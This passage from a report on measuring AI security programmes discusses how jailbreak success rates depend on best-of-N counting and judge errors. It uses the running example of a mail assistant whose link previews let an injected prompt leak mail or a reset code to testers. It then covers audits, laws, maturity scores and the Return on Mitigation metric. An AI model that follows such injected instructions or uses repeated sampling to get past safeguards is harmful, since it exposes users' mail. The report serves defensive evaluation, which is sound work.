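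They then tested the settings that, according to the original study, made the model more vulnerable. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all of them, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the more random settings. In another experiment, they sent each of 160 requests to a model 50 times, at a very random setting and with no attack technique. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 techniques in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

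Measured success rates depend heavily on the counting rule. The mail assistant's preview leak worked in 7% of attempts. If a tester counts a success whenever any of 15 attempts works, the same leak scores about 66%, assuming independent attempts. A supplier's report that uses one rule can't be compared with a maker's test that uses the other until somebody converts the figures.

Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can make comparisons misleading even when the counting rules match. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge, usually another model, is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so it reports 60%. The second system looks much less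 safe, though both are equally vulnerable. In practice, one research team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

The test may also use the wrong attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about politics that a published test treated as forbidden. Only one clearly broke the policy in question, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high attack success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answered reasonable questions.

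To compare January's version of the mail assistant with June's, the maker should therefore keep the following the same:

- The goal, which is that the planted reset code reaches the testers' server. This also removes most of the judging problem, because the code either arrives or doesn't.
- The attacker's knowledge and budget. Each version needs new attacks developed against it as well as a replay of the old ones, since Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks far better than new ones.
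- The number of attempts per attack, and the rule for turning attempts into a score.
- Everything around the model, unless the maker wants to test the whole product. A comparison that changes the model and removes the send tool can't show which of the two helped.

The maker should also keep every attempt in its logs, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't recalculate other people's success rates from the published data. It also needs to make enough attempts to distinguish a change from chance. A fall from 21 successes in 300 to 12 in 300 looks like progress, but is still compatible with no change in the underlying rate.

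Sometimes it is best not to compare success rates. One successful theft of a mailbox proves that the route exists, and the engineers can close it without knowing whether the attack works 3% or 7% of the time.

### Asking someone outside to judge

A company that measures its own security programme chooses the definitions, and its managers' bonuses may depend on the results. An outside evaluator can attack the product, as a testing firm does, or check the company's figures. Checking the figures is cheaper and less common.

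Checking the maker's figures takes a few days. The evaluator draws 50 reports at random from those the maker closed as invalid and judges them again. She also picks 20 findings marked as fixed and retests them on the live product. She should draw both samples herself. If all 20 fixes hold, the share of bad fixes could still be as high as 14%, but if three have to be reopened, the maker has found a problem that its own dashboard didn't show. Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as the incidents at Irregular showed, so the maker should be able to see her method and dispute a result.

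An audit checks whether the company does what its documents promise. An auditor can confirm that each launch on the calendar has a signed threat model and that engineers met their deadlines, but is unlikely to notice that the preview server is missing from the diagram, because that requires thinking like an attacker. Audits are still useful for measures that depend on honest records, such as when a report arrived.

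Laws on the most advanced AI mostly concern the models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model adequately. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires companies to report how often known flaws return. The mail assistant's maker rents its model, so these duties generally fall on the model's supplier. The supplier's published test results may help the maker choose a model, but they don't cover the assistant's link previews or send tool.

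Maturity models score how well developed a company's security practices are. SAMM, from the non-profit group OWASP, grades 15 practices on a scale from 0 to 3. Such a score helps a new team see what it has neglected and gives executives a plan they can fund. But it measures activity, so the maker could earn a good grade for threat modelling in the same quarter that the previews leaked mail, because the reviews took place and the documents exist. If the grade and the repeat rate both rose, that would suggest the team was improving its documentation but not its security.

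Vendors propose measuring a programme's value in money. In *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*, Sprague, chief executive of the bounty-programme vendor HackerOne, recommends "Return on Mitigation", which estimates the losses a company avoided by finding and fixing flaws before attackers used them. This is appealing because ordinary return on investment does not count the losses from thefts that were prevented.

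Somebody has to guess how likely the theft was. Suppose the maker fixes eight Critical flaws in a year, a theft would cost £2 million, and the outside programme costs £468,000.

| Chance that an attacker would have used each flaw | Loss avoided | Return on each pound spent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £4,000,000 | £8.50 |
| 6% | £960,000 | £2.10 |
| 1% | £160,000 | £0.30 |

Return on Mitigation can make the same eight fixes look very worthwhile or wasteful depending on one assumption, which the seller may supply. The result also improves when engineers write worse code, because there are more losses to avoid, and it includes flaws that staff would have found a week later without the programme. The metric is more useful for choosing between two ways of spending the same money, with the same guesses applied to both, than for proving that either was worth it.

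### Whether to publish the results

A business deciding whether to let the mail assistant read its correspondence can't spend a month testing the product, so a published record of repair times would give it better evidence than a marketing page. Publication also makes it harder to change definitions quietly. If the maker reports its internal-first share every year together with the number of outside reports, anyone can see when the share rose because outside reports fell. Other companies can also learn from the published causes.

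Publishing a list of open findings and their ages, however, would help attackers directly. Honest companies may also look worse than careless ones, since a firm that tests hard and counts everything will publish larger numbers. Lawyers worry, with some justification, that a customer who loses mail will quote the figures in court. And once a number is public, managers have a stronger motive to improve it by the easiest means, such as narrowing the scope.

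Most of these objections apply to publishing open flaws or bare totals. The maker could publish once a year, covering only flaws that it fixed at least three months earlier, and give the definition and counts beside each percentage. OpenAI left such counts out of the figures from its security sprint. The remaining objection, that careful companies look worse, is harder to answer until several competitors publish figures using the same definitions. A small company that publishes first takes a commercial risk, so it could reasonably start by showing the figures to business customers under a confidentiality agreement.

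Publishing the method can also make the results more accurate. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues released a study of how often different people find the same vulnerability. They had relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those labels came from Google's automated testing or marked several reports by the same person. After feedback from readers, they checked the records by hand and published lower rates for Chrome and Firefox that October.
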